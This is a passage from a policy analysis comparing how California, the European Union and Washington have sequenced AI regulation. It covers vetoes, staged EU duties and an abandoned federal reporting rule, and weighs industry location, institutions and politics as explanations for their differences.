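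Washington can also learn from other governments. Developers publish safety frameworks because California requires it, and they answer to the European Commission because they sell in Europe. Washington can therefore wait at less risk than if every government waited. But a federal ban on state AI laws would remove some of the evidence that a policy of waiting depends on.

In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due about 120 days later, around the start of February 2027.

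### The three sequences compared

| Question | California | European Union | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| What came first? | A veto, then an expert report | A broad law with staged duties | A proposed reporting rule, later abandoned |
| What did it teach? | Which evidence was missing and which duties could pass | General-purpose models needed their own rules, and standards take longer than planned | Little directly, because the rule never took effect |
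| Did later steps use the lesson? | Partly: disclosure and audit standards followed, but before the first official summaries | Yes, by adding rules for those models and moving the high-risk dates | Partly: the accord covers hacking by models, but requires no reports |
| What did it cost or close off? | Two years without a law on auditors, and no compulsory audits yet | Wasted preparation, later protection and less credible deadlines | Regular reports to the government, and any penalty for a broken promise |

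### Why the three differ

The governments agree more about which dangers matter than about policy. California's law, the EU's Code and the White House accord all deal with cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons and models that act outside their developers' control. All three also give outside assessors some role. The governments disagree mainly about whether the law should compel developers to act. Part of that disagreement is about risk, since someone who thinks losing to China is the greater danger will accept fewer checks at home. But other explanations for the disagreement fit the facts at least as well.

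One possible explanation is where the companies are. Newsom began his veto message by pointing out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California, so a rule that drove them away would reduce jobs and tax revenue in his state. Europe has few frontier developers, and the cost of its rules for general-purpose models falls largely on American companies, whereas the duties that the EU postponed fall on many European manufacturers, banks and employers. This pattern is consistent with governments going easier on their own industries, but also with the EU delaying only the duties that lacked finished standards. The dates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

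Institutions affect how much a government puts into one law. California's legislature can return to a subject every year, so Wiener could accept a weak bill in 2025 and leave audits for later. The EU took more than three years to bring its law from proposal into force, which gave legislators a reason to include as much as they could. Congress passes few laws of this kind, so presidents rely on orders that their successors can revoke. The accord is no more secure than those orders, because it depends on the companies and on the interest of whoever is president.

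Politics explains Washington's change of direction better than evidence does. When Biden's administration proposed its reporting rule in 2024, the leading companies were based where they are now, and Congress was just as slow. California's working group reported that the evidence of danger had grown by June 2025, citing developers' own warnings that their models might soon help novices make biological weapons. The new administration still dropped the rule.

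Politics probably mattered in California too. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, which the same senator wrote. If his main objection to SB 1047 had been that a computing threshold misses dangerous small models, he should have objected to SB 53 as well, because it also uses one. But SB 53 required much less of the companies and had the support of Anthropic, one of the developers it would regulate.
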